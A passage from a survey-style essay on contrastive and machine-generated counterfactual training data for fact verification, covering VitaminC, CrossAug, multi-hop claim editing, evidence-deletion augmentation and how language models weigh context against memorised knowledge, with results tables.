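| Prius sold more than 5 million units, less than 65.5% of sales | refuted | supported |

Neither claim repeats a figure from the evidence, so a classifier can't find the supporting sentence by matching words. It has to work out that 4.7 is less than 5 and that 66.8 is more than 65.5.

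The verdicts are based only on what the evidence states, which need not be true. For example, the new Prius sentence gives a higher total for sales up to July 2014 than the old one gives for sales up to September 2014, so at least one of the dates or totals must be wrong.

When a revision added a fact without contradicting anything, the annotators wrote a single claim, and the version without the fact got the verdict "not enough information". The real revisions produced 325,724 pairs, about three per revision. That is slightly more than one pair for every sentence the annotators had screened, so the low yield of the search didn't make the data too expensive. When three more people labelled 2,000 pairs, agreement among the four labels was 0.71, close to the figures for FEVER and SNLI.

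### Edits found in the world and edits made to order

In the studies of film reviews, sexism and hate speech, people edited texts because a researcher had asked them to change the label. The Wikipedia editor who updated the Prius figures had no label in mind. Wikipedia revisions should therefore lack the patterns that such instructions produce, such as inserting "not" to create a contradiction. They are also less minimal: the Prius revision changed three figures and a month at once, and an editor may change anything else in the sentence that needs changing.

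Real revisions have a bias of their own, though, because they cover only facts that change or that people get wrong. About 15% of the claims drawn from them are about COVID-19, and about half concern quantities. Schuster and colleagues therefore added 163,180 pairs that annotators created from FEVER in the same way as the symmetric test. These pairs could include facts that no Wikipedia editor would revise. For example, annotators could pair the claim that a president had honoured Tom Hanks with fictional evidence that refutes it.

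The researchers sorted 100 claims of each kind by hand:

| What the claim is about | Real revisions | Edits made to order |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities | 48% | 9% |
| Dates | 9% | 15% |
| Facts about a person or thing | 23% | 58% |
| Events | 14% | 14% |
| Other | 6% | 4% |

Combining the two sources gives more variety than either has alone, and variety helped most in Joshi and He's experiments on inference.

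The real edits were much harder for a classifier trained on FEVER. ALBERT-xlarge, the larger of the two ALBERT models, got 84.2% of the made-to-order test pairs right but only 58.6% of the real ones. Always answering "supported" would have scored about 50% on either set. Some of this gap must come from the source of the claims, since the made-to-order pairs were based on FEVER claims and the real ones weren't. Only the real pairs include the third verdict.

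The "not enough information" verdict leaves a small gap in the protection against claim-only shortcuts. Every claim in the made-to-order part appears once as supported and once as refuted, but in the real part the second verdict can be either "refuted" or "not enough information". A classifier that sees only the claims scored 50% on the real part. It could hardly have scored more, because about half of these pairs are supported and nearly every claim has one supported pair. However, a claim's wording could still help a classifier choose between the other two verdicts once it has ruled out support. This choice comes up often, since about 42% of the unsupported real test pairs have the verdict "not enough information".

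### What training on VitaminC changed

Schuster and colleagues trained ALBERT on FEVER, on VitaminC, and on both together. As a control, they also trained it on FEVER plus the inference dataset MNLI. The table below gives the accuracy of ALBERT-xlarge (in %), except in the last row, which gives the share of FEVER claims on which the verdict changed when the evidence did.

| Test | FEVER only | FEVER + MNLI | FEVER + VitaminC | VitaminC only |
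|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 96.47 | 96.81 | 96.05 | 75.99 |
| Adversarial claims | 72.58 | 69.97 | 80.94 | 82.51 |
| Symmetric test | 87.08 | 89.75 | 94.80 | 94.80 |
| Adversarial inference (ANLI) | 36.03 | 37.66 | 40.31 | 42.66 |
| Verdict changes with the evidence | 64.59 | 70.44 | 90.94 | 89.57 |

Adding VitaminC to FEVER lowered the classifier's score on FEVER itself by 0.4 points, but raised it by 7.7 points on the symmetric test and by 8.4 points on adversarial claims, which teams in a public contest had written to break FEVER-trained systems. The classifier also changed its verdict far more often when the evidence changed. This is a much better trade-off than in the equal-size tests on sentiment, sexism and hate speech, where BERT lost 3 to 5 points in-domain. However, those tests kept the training set the same size, while VitaminC enlarged it, and edits had also been added to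 a large set of film reviews without lowering in-domain scores.

The gain on ANLI is less impressive. Crowdworkers wrote ANLI's items over three rounds to fool models trained on MNLI and FEVER. Accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, so the classifier was still wrong most of the time, and guessing among the three possible answers would score about 33%. The gain also depended on the model. The smaller ALBERT rose from 32.9% to 38.5%, but BERT fell from 34.5% to 34.1%.

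Schuster and colleagues report larger gains in their abstract: 10% on adversarial fact verification and 6% on adversarial inference. These figures match the results of the model trained on VitaminC alone, which gets only 76% of FEVER right. Anyone who wants to keep the FEVER score can expect the smaller gains.

The symmetric test also favors VitaminC, because a third of VitaminC's pairs come from annotators who followed the same procedure that produced the test, starting from the same source of claims. The measure of changed verdicts has a similar problem, since it too pairs FEVER claims with contrastive evidence. Schuster and colleagues didn't report a model trained on the real revisions alone, so their results don't show how much of the gain on the symmetric test depends on this resemblance. The adversarial claims are better evidence because the contestants who wrote them used other methods.

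### The same number of examples

VitaminC is large, so adding it to FEVER gives a classifier much more text to learn from. The researchers trained every model for the same number of steps, repeating examples from the smaller datasets. This equalises the amount of training but not the variety of the text.

One experiment kept the training set at 100,000 supported and refuted examples and changed only the proportions of VitaminC and FEVER. Accuracy on the adversarial claims and the symmetric test kept rising as VitaminC's share increased. Replacing FEVER examples with VitaminC examples therefore helped even at this size, whereas edits to inference data had lost their advantage beyond about 2,000 examples.

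The MNLI control supports the same conclusion, since adding MNLI to FEVER lowered the score on adversarial claims by 2.6 points. Adding ANLI brought that score to only 73%, although it raised the symmetric score to 91%, more than half of the gain from adding VitaminC. Other difficult data can therefore raise the symmetric score too, but the gain on adversarial claims seems to depend on something that VitaminC has and the inference datasets lack.

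The effect of training on VitaminC doesn't necessarily come from the pairing. VitaminC also differs from FEVER in its claims and evidence, with many more quantities and fewer telltale phrases. A cleaner comparison, which Schuster and colleagues didn't run, would train on the same number of VitaminC claim-evidence pairs, each drawn from a different revision, so that no claim appears with both versions of its evidence.

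There is still good evidence that models learn more from VitaminC than its format. MNLI is neither contrastive nor drawn from Wikipedia, yet a model trained only on VitaminC labelled 79% of MNLI's pairs correctly, compared with 89% for a model trained on MNLI itself. A model trained only on FEVER labelled 38% correctly, which is little better than guessing.

However, the VitaminC-only model does worse on FEVER, getting 24% of the test pairs wrong, compared with less than 4% for the FEVER-trained model. Part of this gap is expected because the VitaminC-only model lacks the claim-only shortcut, which still works on FEVER's own test. Another likely cause is the third verdict, which covers claims that lack enough information. FEVER supplies no evidence for these claims, so the researchers had to pair them with neutral sentences from an article that a keyword search ranked highly. In VitaminC,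 insufficient evidence is usually a version of the right sentence with one fact missing, and it shares more words with the claim. A model trained on only one kind of insufficient evidence may well misclassify the other.

The changed words in each pair also show which part of the evidence matters, so Schuster and colleagues used the pairs to train a model that marks the decisive words in a sentence. Its F1 against human markings rose from 37 to 47 when it learned from the revisions. They also trained a classifier to flag Wikipedia edits that change a fact. It reached a macro F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.64 for a rule that measures how much of the sentence changed.

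### Checking summaries against their sources

Since then, VitaminC has been used mainly in factual-consistency checking, which tests whether a machine-written text is supported by its source. The task has the same form as fact checking with given evidence, and small errors matter in the same way. For example, a summary that gives the old sales figure is wrong, even though it looks almost identical to one that gives the new figure.

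*SummaC* (2021) compared inference models for use as the core of a summary checker. The model trained on both MNLI and VitaminC performed best and became the default, though models trained on either dataset alone came close. *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (2024) still used an ALBERT-xlarge trained on both datasets. The company Vectara included VitaminC in the training data of an openly available checker and used the checker's scores to rank language models by how often their summaries depart from the source.

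Other researchers use the dataset as a test. *TRUE* (2022), a collection of tests for consistency checkers, includes it alongside FEVER. Using one dataset for both purposes makes some scores hard to interpret. *Text Alignment Is An Efficient Unified Model for Massive NLP Tasks* (2023) presents a checker that had VitaminC in its training data and compares it with six others:

| Test | Best of the six others (AUC) | New checker, larger version (AUC) |
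|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | 79.1 | 98.3 |
| FRANK (summaries) | 88.5 | 91.4 |
| SummEval (summaries) | 81.2 | 83.8 |

The lead is 19 points on VitaminC, which was in the training data, and about 3 points on the two sets of summaries, which weren't. The lead on new texts should be closer to 3 points, and it can't all be due to VitaminC, since the checker had also trained on many other datasets. When Vectara reports its result on *TRUE*, it avoids testing on training data by leaving out VitaminC and the two other datasets it had trained on.

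*R2VC* (Dixit and Pandey, 2026) fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter model on VitaminC and puts it in a pipeline that searches Wikipedia, generates 16 candidate verdicts and uses a separate inference model to choose among them. Dixit and Pandey report 99.78% on VitaminC, but they also say they fine-tuned on all of its splits, which would include the test set. The FEVER result doesn't have this problem, and there the pipeline scored 84.7%, ten points more than the model without it. Most of that gain depended on choosing among the candidates. Without this step, accuracy fell to 76.2%, even though the model had still trained on VitaminC.

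In 2026, researchers also began to use the pairs for tasks other than giving a verdict. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) builds sets of 24 to 32 claims, each with 2 to 6 contradictions taken from refuted pairs, and tests whether a system can find and remove the contradictions. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses VitaminC to test whether a system retrieves evidence on both sides of a claim.

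This last use exposes a limit of the dataset. A system that collects its own evidence can find both the old and the new Prius sentence, so neither "supported" nor "refuted" is the only correct verdict. The study had to exclude such claims when it measured accuracy. VitaminC tests whether a model bases its verdict on the sentence it is given, but not whether it can decide which version of a page to believe, which a fact checker also has to do.

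### Larger models and the numbers in the evidence

Schuster and colleagues showed GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, six solved examples and then tested it on a few from VitaminC. When the evidence put the population of Beaverton, Oregon, at 86,205, GPT-3 labelled the claim that fewer than 90,000 people live there false. It gave the right verdict only when the claim repeated the exact figure. It also answered "neither" to a claim that Turner Broadcasting owns Cartoon Network, whether the evidence named Warner Bros. or Disney as the owner. ALBERT trained on VitaminC got all of these right. The trial was too small to measure GPT-3's accuracy, but model size alone evidently hadn't produced the sensitivity that ALBERT learned from contrastive pairs.

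Much smaller models now do this well without special training. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on the real revisions in which a number changes. They paired each of 5,227 test-set claims with one sentence that supports it and one that refutes it, and counted a pair as correct only if the model judged both sentences correctly. This measure is stricter than the share of changed verdicts, because a change in the wrong direction doesn't count.

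They also fine-tuned the model in three ways. One training set came from QuanTemp, a collection of real-world numerical claims in which a program had altered the numbers while the evidence stayed the same. Another consisted of 16,000 examples from VitaminC, where the evidence changes and the claim stays the same. The accuracies (in %) were:

| Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on | VitaminC, single verdicts | VitaminC, both verdicts in a pair | QuanTemp, with altered claims |
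|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.96 | 84.25 | – |
| Altered claims | 78.35 | 54.45 | 97.52 |
| VitaminC | 98.05 | 96.56 | 80.86 |
| Both | 98.25 | 97.15 | 98.20 |

The untuned model's score understates its ability, because the 6% of examples on which it gave no readable verdict count as errors. It was right on 96.7% of the rest. It also wrote several hundred tokens of reasoning before each verdict, while the fine-tuned models answered immediately.

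Training on altered claims made the model much worse at reading altered evidence. The error rates that Aarnes and Setty report imply that it returned the same verdict for both sentences in about 45% of the pairs. For instance, it classified "$24.9 million" as supporting a claim of more than $25 million. In the altered claims, the program had usually moved the number well away from the evidence, so checking whether two numbers were roughly equal was enough. The model applied the same test to VitaminC. A prompt that explained this mistake recovered only about half of the loss.

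Joshi and He found the same narrowness in edits to inference data, except that here it lies in which of the two texts changes. The remedy is again more varied training data. The model trained on both kinds of data beat each model trained on only one kind, even on that model's own test, though by less than a point.

Routine deduplication can easily remove the benefit of contrastive data. The researchers' software removed training examples with duplicate claims. Because VitaminC uses each claim at least twice, this would have discarded one half of every pair and cut the 16,000 examples to 7,987. The researchers noticed this and changed the rule so that two examples counted as duplicates only if both the claim and the verdict were the same.

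### Evidence that contradicts what a model has learned

VitaminC was also meant to make models rely on the evidence over facts learned in pretraining. Whether current models do so depends heavily on how the question is presented.

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models 450 questions, such as who directed a certain film, each preceded by one sentence with a wrong answer. When the sentence appeared without any reminder of what the model had learned, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. The models may not have known the answers to some of the more obscure questions, but on the best-known third of the subjects, four of the five still followed the false sentence at least 94% of the time, and Llama 4 Maverick followed it 72% of the time.

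In a second condition, the model answered from memory before seeing the contradicting sentence. Claude now followed the sentence 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. All five models followed it less often when the subject was well known. Llama 4 Maverick followed it for 85% of the least-known subjects and 54% of the best-known ones. The order of steps therefore matters in automated fact checking, because a model that writes down what it recalls about a claim before reading the evidence would be in this second condition.

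The quality of the edit also matters. Jeripity Venkata compares two older studies that seem to disagree. In one, models answered from memory about 47% of the time when researchers had swapped a name in a passage. In the other, they followed fluently written counter-evidence about 96% of the time. He attributes the difference to the swapped name, which makes the passage look implausible because the rest of it still fits the original fact. If so, tests with crude edits underestimate how often models would follow real revisions, where a Wikipedia editor has normally made the whole sentence fit.

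Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, found more reliance on memory than Jeripity Venkata did. They used only questions that a model had consistently answered the same way, then told it to answer from the passage alone. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted its earlier answer than when the passage agreed with it. These implausible passages are much less plausible than anything in VitaminC. One attributes the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a dance party. Ignoring such a passage would often be sensible, but here the model had been told to rely on it.

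The opposite instruction, to ignore the passage and rely on its own knowledge, also failed with GPT-5.2. The model got 89.2% right when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. So the model draws on both its memory and the passage even when told to use only one, and plausible contradictions influence it more than implausible ones.

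None of these experiments tests what models do when evidence is missing rather than contradictory. Deng and colleagues found that models often kept their verdicts after the sentences justifying them were removed. A model can therefore follow a contradicting sentence nearly every time and still rely on memory, without indicating it, when the evidence is inconclusive. VitaminC's real revisions include both contradicting and inconclusive evidence, but a test restricted to supported and refuted pairs, such as the one with Qwen3-8B, leaves out the inconclusive cases.

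Checkers built from general language models also mix memory with evidence. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether free-text answers matched a reference answer. Its agreement with human annotators was 0.79, while the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.90. In one case, the source text recommended motor oil for a toothache, and the answer repeated this. The answer also stated that home treatment was possible, which was all the reference answer said, but GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous. A consistency checker has to report that such an answer matches its source, even though a safety filter should object to the advice.

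## Automatically generated counterfactuals for fact checking

VitaminC took its revised sentences from existing Wikipedia edits, but people still had to screen some 300,000 edits and write every claim. A program that writes both the sentences and the claims would remove most of that work. The risk is that the new text doesn't change the verdict, just as most machine edits of hate speech failed to change the label.

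### Changing the claim, then the evidence

*CrossAug* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2021) automated the four-way construction of the symmetric test. The researchers fine-tuned BART, a language model, on true claims and false versions of them written by people. Given a FEVER claim that the evidence supports, BART rewrites it so that the evidence refutes it. A program then finds the words that changed, looks for the old words in the evidence and makes the same replacement there.

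In their example, the claim is that *Little Miss Sunshine* was filmed over 30 days. BART changed "over 30 days" to "less than 10 days", and the program made the same change in the evidence. The original evidence supports the original claim and refutes the new one, while the altered evidence does the reverse. The altered sentence reads badly ("took place less than 10 days in Arizona"), but a classifier can't exploit that, because the sentence appears with both verdicts.

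The program does not edit the evidence if more than three words of the claim changed, since longer replacements often produced nonsense. It still keeps the new claim, paired with the original evidence. Such a claim appears in training only as refuted, so a classifier can again learn to label some claims without using the evidence.

Lee and colleagues added about 140,000 machine-made pairs to FEVER and trained BERT on the result. They compared this with paraphrasing the claims, with reweighting, and with training BERT alongside a claim-only model, as Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had done. The accuracies (in %) are averages of five runs:

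| Method | FEVER | Symmetric test | Adversarial claims | Fool Me Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER only | 86.2 | 58.8 | 49.7 | 40.8 |
| Paraphrased claims | 84.3 | 59.0 | 52.5 | 40.6 |
| Reweighting | 85.6 | 61.9 | 49.9 | 43.8 |
| Claim-only model alongside | 86.5 | 65.3 | 51.1 | 46.7 |
| CrossAug | 85.3 | 68.9 | 51.8 | 44.2 |
| CrossAug, new claims only | 85.7 | 61.0 | 52.0 | 43.1 |
| CrossAug, altered evidence only | 85.9 | 67.1 | 51.5 | 43.7 |

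CrossAug's ten-point gain is on the symmetric test, which has the same four-way design as its training pairs. On the adversarial claims it gained 2.1 points, and paraphrasing, which changes no verdicts, did slightly better. On Fool Me Twice, a set of claims that crowdworkers wrote for a game, CrossAug gained 3.4 points, but the claim-only model gained 5.9. So CrossAug also helps on tests without this design, but no more than methods that use no counterfactuals.

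In the last two rows, altered evidence alone produced most of the symmetric gain, and new claims alone produced little of it. One would expect this if the main benefit comes from showing the same claim with both verdicts.

Lee and colleagues did not compare their generated pairs with human-edited ones. Thorne and Vlachos gained 4.4 points from about 700 human-made pairs, but that gain doesn't show which kind is better, because Thorne and Vlachos used a version of the symmetric test on which BERT started with a much higher score.

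CrossAug has a clearer advantage when data are scarce. With at most 2,427 FEVER examples, it improved results on all the tests, while the claim-only model barely helped except on Fool Me Twice. With plenty of data, other methods may remove the shortcut better. The survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) describes CLEVER, which subtracts the output of a claim-only model from the output of a model given both the claim and the evidence. CLEVER adds no data and beat CrossAug by at least 5.85 points on claims without the usual bias.

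### Claims that need several documents

CrossAug searches a single piece of evidence for the words to replace, but claims in the HoVer dataset need two to four pieces. One claim states that the Ford Fusion came out for the 2006 model year and that the 1997 CART Rookie of the Year drives it in NASCAR's Sprint Cup. The first document gives the model year, the second states that Patrick Carpentier raced a Fusion, and the third names him as the Rookie of the Year. Carpentier's name isn't in the claim, but it connects the last two documents. If an edit changes the name in only one of them, nobody can check the claim.

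Zhu, Si and colleagues (2023), in *EXPLAIN, EDIT, GENERATE*, designed a longer procedure for such claims:

1. An explanation model marks the sentences and words in the evidence that decide the verdict.
2. If the evidence supports the claim, a program alters names, places, dates and numbers among those words. It might change 2006 to 2008, or swap two people. It makes each change in every document where the word occurs. A RoBERTa checker must then find that the altered evidence refutes the original claim, or the program discards the example.
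3. T5, a language model fine-tuned to write claims from evidence, writes ten claims that the altered evidence should support. The decoding method pushes it to use a decisive name or number from each document. If the original claim was false, T5 works from the unaltered evidence.
4. The checker compares each new claim with the original evidence and rejects it if the verdict hasn't changed. Of the rest, the program keeps the one closest to the original claim in meaning and in the names it mentions.

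The rules are crude. In the Ford example, the software mislabelled Ford as a person and swapped the name with Carpentier's, which makes the racing driver a car manufacturer. Zhu and colleagues chose a small fine-tuned T5 over ChatGPT partly because such altered evidence often contradicts what a large model has learned, and the model may then generate irrelevant text or none at all.

The new claims can also differ from the originals by much more than a minimal edit. One original claim concerned a 1994 British romantic comedy in which Charlotte Coleman played Scarlett. In the new claim, Marmalade Atkins directed a 1948 comedy in which Reg Presley played Charlotte Coleman. (Atkins is a character Coleman once played, and Presley wrote a song that features in the original film.) The evidence doesn't clearly refute this claim, because it mentions no such film, and the label "not enough information"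 would fit at least as well.

Zhu and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 18,171 HoVer examples, with and without machine-written claims. The last column is for the larger of two T5 models, and the accuracies are in %:

| Test | HoVer only | + CrossAug | + ChatGPT | + Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HoVer | 82.6 | 82.3 | 80.1 | 83.2 |
| FEVER | 76.7 | 65.9 | 77.8 | 78.1 |
| FEVEROUS (Wikipedia text and tables) | 69.4 | 70.1 | 69.0 | 71.6 |
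| PolitiHop (politics) | 48.7 | 54.6 | 44.5 | 47.1 |
| SciFact (science) | 62.8 | 58.0 | 60.6 | 62.8 |
| HealthVer (health) | 55.0 | 49.2 | 51.8 | 55.8 |
| PubHealth (health) | 53.0 | 39.2 | 45.0 | 56.6 |
| Fool Me Twice | 61.5 | 56.1 | 50.7 | 61.2 |
| VitaminC | 67.1 | 61.7 | 68.1 | 67.7 |
| Average without HoVer | 61.8 | 56.8 | 58.5 | 62.6 |

The average gain on outside data is real but tiny, at 0.8 points. With the smaller T5 it was 0.9, and the largest gains were 4.2 points on PolitiHop and 2.7 on SciFact. The published percentages fit test sets of 119 and 188 claims, so each of these two gains is probably a difference of five claims. RoBERTa chose between two verdicts, so its scores near 50% on politics and health suggest that little of what it learned from HoVer carried over to those subjects.

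The other methods considerably worsened performance, though the comparison puts CrossAug at a disadvantage. Zhu and colleagues tested only its new claims and not its altered evidence, which had produced most of the improvement in the original study. The training data included all 11,003 of the new claims, labelled as refuted. According to an automatic check, only 31% of CrossAug's claims had changed the verdict, so most were probably wrongly labelled as refuted.

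By the same check, 42% of ChatGPT's claims changed the verdict, compared with 61% of Polyjuice's and 94% of those from Zhu and colleagues' method. I would discount the last figure somewhat, because the check used a RoBERTa classifier trained on HoVer and a very similar classifier had already filtered that method's claims. Before that filtering the rate was 84%, still well above the other two. Three postgraduates who rated claims for 60 originals also preferred Zhu and colleagues' method.

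Adding the altered evidence to the training data had no consistent effect. With the smaller T5, accuracy rose from 52.9% to 57.1% on PolitiHop but fell from 53.5% to 47.9% on PubHealth. This study had no training set of human edits either. It used VitaminC and Fool Me Twice only as test sets, and the method made almost no difference on them.

### Training a model to explain its verdict

A classifier that returns only "refuted" gives readers no reason to believe the verdict. *Mining the Explainability and Generalization* (Lu and Liu, 2024) used Zhu and colleagues' program to make extra training data for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, a language model that also explains its answers.

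For each claim, Llama 2 wrote one explanation for the correct verdict and another for the wrong one. For a refuted counterfactual, the prompt could also include the words the program had altered, which helped the model identify the actual contradiction. Lu and Liu then used a version of *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model to give the better of two answers a higher probability than the worse one.

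Removing the counterfactuals lowered accuracy on HoVer from 81.3% to 80.1%, though some of that difference may come from having less training data. Replacing preference training with ordinary fine-tuning had a far larger effect, lowering accuracy to 58.0%. Lu and Liu made the counterfactuals from HoVer itself, so a gain there may not carry over to other datasets. Their model did well on others, but every model in that comparison was trained with counterfactuals, so the effect of the counterfactuals there is unknown.

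For claims that need three or four documents to check, Llama 2 wrote a reasonable explanation only 56% of the time, even when the prompt gave it the right verdict. The preferred answer in a training pair could therefore have the right verdict but a bad explanation.

### Deleting the decisive words

CrossAug and the method of Zhu and colleagues produce supported and refuted claims. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2022) uses a program to produce examples of the third verdict, insufficient evidence. The program deletes a whole sentence from the evidence or a part of a sentence that the grammar doesn't need, such as a date, an adjective or a subordinate clause.

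Deleting part of the evidence doesn't always change the verdict. If the claim is that Efraim Diveroli went to federal prison, and the evidence gives his sentence as four years in federal prison, deleting "four" makes no difference. Atanasova and colleagues therefore trained BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, and when augmenting the data for one model, they kept a shortened text only if the other two both predicted "not enough information".

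They also picked a sentence from the same document that shared many words with the claim. Adding it to the full evidence left the verdict unchanged, and they used it alone as another example of insufficient evidence. These examples discourage a classifier from treating shared words as support.

To see how far one can trust the models' agreement, they had crowdworkers judge 3,000 shortened texts:

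| Verdict of the three models | Texts | People found the evidence insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| All "not enough information" | 1,000 | 972 |
| Divided | 1,000 | 823 |
| All still sure of a verdict | 1,000 | 430 |

The result in the first row is very good for automatic labels, although training required only two models to agree, not three. But the filter also discards most of the useful hard cases. In the second row, 82% of the texts did lack the decisive fact, and at least one of the models could have learned from each of them.

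The same 3,000 texts served as a test. Macro F1 scores, here as percentages, rose for every model on every dataset:

| Training data | BERT, shortened evidence | RoBERTa, shortened evidence | BERT, ordinary test | RoBERTa, ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 59.5 | 59.1 | 87.2 | 88.7 |
| FEVER + deletions | 67.2 | 69.6 | 87.9 | 89.2 |
| HoVer | 58.2 | 64.8 | 80.8 | 83.4 |
| HoVer + deletions | 75.0 | 77.1 | 81.9 | 83.7 |
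| VitaminC | 58.5 | 69.1 | 82.3 | 85.0 |
| VitaminC + deletions | 72.9 | 75.8 | 83.6 | 85.7 |

Deletions also slightly improved the ordinary scores, so the models hadn't just become more likely to answer "not enough information". VitaminC is human-made contrastive data and already contains this verdict, yet deletions still added 7 to 14 points for these two models, which shows that they complement human edits. Atanasova and colleagues didn't compare deletions with the same number of new human edits.

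One FEVER claim was that Celine Dion's album *Unison* first came out on Atlantic Records, but the shortened evidence contained only the release date. BERT originally classified the claim as "supported", but after training on deletions it classified it as "not enough information". Some errors remained, such as RoBERTa classifying a claim about a man knighted in 1920 as "supported" when the evidence had been cut to "He was knighted".

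The large gains are on a test made with the same kind of deletion as the augmentation data. In a second test, Atanasova and colleagues replaced the evidence with text that belonged to another claim but shared words with this one. RoBERTa trained on FEVER recognised 81.9% of these cases before augmentation and 94.7% after, but the augmentation data included sentences with shared words, which had prepared it for this test. ALBERT trained on VitaminC fell from 80.7% to 75.7% after augmentation.

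Results from Qiu and colleagues give some reason to doubt that a classifier trained on one kind of missing evidence will recognise other kinds. Their classifier trained on placeholders recognised none of the 54 cases with relevant but inconclusive evidence, and one trained on unrelated passages recognised only 22%. Training on a mixture of five kinds, including relevant but inconclusive evidence, raised this to 92%.

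Fine-tuning can also destroy an ability a newer model already has. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B recognised 96% of claims with insufficient evidence, partly because it gave the insufficient-evidence verdict too often. After fine-tuning with a fixed placeholder for all insufficient evidence, it recognised 1%. After fine-tuning with the mixture, it recognised 86% and also got better at identifying refuted claims.

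### Synthetic pairs for current language models

Aarnes and Setty used a program to alter the numbers in true claims so that they became false. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on ordinary claims reduced the share of these altered claims it detected as false from 62.8% to 8.7%, apparently because it learned to label any claim that resembled its evidence as true. Fine-tuning on both ordinary and altered claims raised the share to 97.7%. GPT-5.4 Pro detected 74.0% without fine-tuning.

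Much of the gap between the fine-tuned model and GPT-5.4 Pro comes from one labelling decision. In about a fifth of the altered claims, the program had replaced the number with "#" symbols, and the researchers counted these claims as false. GPT-5.4 Pro labelled them false only 17% of the time, which seems defensible, since a claim with its number hidden is more unreadable than false. Without those claims, GPT-5.4 Pro would average about 87% and the fine-tuned model about 97%.

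The gain carried over to Spanish, where the model caught 97.1% of altered true claims after fine-tuning only on English ones. However, the same kind of program had altered the Spanish claims. On VitaminC, where people had altered the evidence by hand, this training hurt performance, as the previous section described.

Elaraby and Maheswari (2025), in *SynClaimEval*, used GPT-4o to write the claims. GPT-4o summarised long documents, such as government reports and medical papers, and wrote claims that each document supports. One claim, for example, was that staff pay made up about 90% of the spending from a US Senate office account. GPT-4o then made false counterparts to such claims, either by adding a plausible fact that the document doesn't contain or by contradicting one that it does.

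This study had a human-written baseline, ANLI, although ANLI's items are adversarial inference examples and not minimal edits. The F1 scores for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Fine-tuned on | GPT-4o's own kind of claims | Sentences from summaries | Claims about financial reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| ANLI | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o's claims | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Both | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

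On financial reports, which weren't among the sources of the training claims, GPT-4o's claims helped a little more than ANLI, and combining the two helped most. On summaries, all three training sets made the model slightly worse. With Qwen-2.5-7B, which started out stronger, the synthetic claims instead raised the score on summaries from 0.67 to about 0.70 but lowered it on financial reports from 0.66 to between 0.60 and 0.62.

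The wording of machine-written claims doesn't necessarily give away their labels more than that of human-written ones. In the thesis *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025), classifiers that saw only the claim, without the evidence, scored closer to chance when trained on generated scientific claims than when trained on the original claims in SciFact.

### Checking whether the verdict changed

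Writing a good edit isn't obviously easier for facts than for hate speech. ChatGPT changed the verdict in only 42% of Zhu and colleagues' claims, while Sen and colleagues had found that it changed the label in 58% of its hate speech edits. Checking the edits is easier for facts, however. A checker can tell whether a sentence gives a film's release date by reading it, but has to apply a disputed definition and guess what the writer meant to decide whether a rewritten post is still hateful.

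The agreement figures fit this. Crowdworkers who judged shortened evidence had an agreement score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect, while Vidgen and colleagues' trained annotators reached only 0.52 to 0.55 in their later rounds of hate speech. Three annotators confirmed between 97% and 99% of GPT-4o's labels in a sample of 540 claims from Elaraby and Maheswari. The task alone doesn't explain that high rate, because GPT-4o is a better model than the ChatGPT that edited hate speech.

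Some facts are less clear than a date. For example, one FEVER claim is that Richard Rutowski "heavily revised" a screenplay. If the evidence shows only that he revised it, a checker has to decide how much "heavily" matters. In Atanasova and colleagues' test, models detected missing adverbs less often than any other type of deletion, in 21% of cases compared with 63% for missing dates.

Evidence that nearly settles a claim is also hard to label reliably. Qiu and colleagues used a program to collect 250 relevant passages that were supposed to be insufficient to settle a claim. People found that 10.8% supported or refuted the claim, were ambiguous, or were otherwise unusable. The two annotators mostly agreed on which passages were insufficient, but agreed only 55% of the time on the type of insufficiency.

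If a model checks the generated examples, its errors carry over into the data. In 430 of the 1,000 cases where BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT all still gave a verdict, people found that the necessary fact was missing. Because all three models agreed on these cases, a filter built from them would not catch the missing facts and would leave such examples out of training.

Fact-checking systems still struggle with missing evidence on real claims. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports that in the second AVeriTeC contest, which uses claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated, no system scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence. Deleting evidence gives a model practice with insufficient evidence but not with conflicting evidence, where the model has to detect that sources disagree even if each one is clear.
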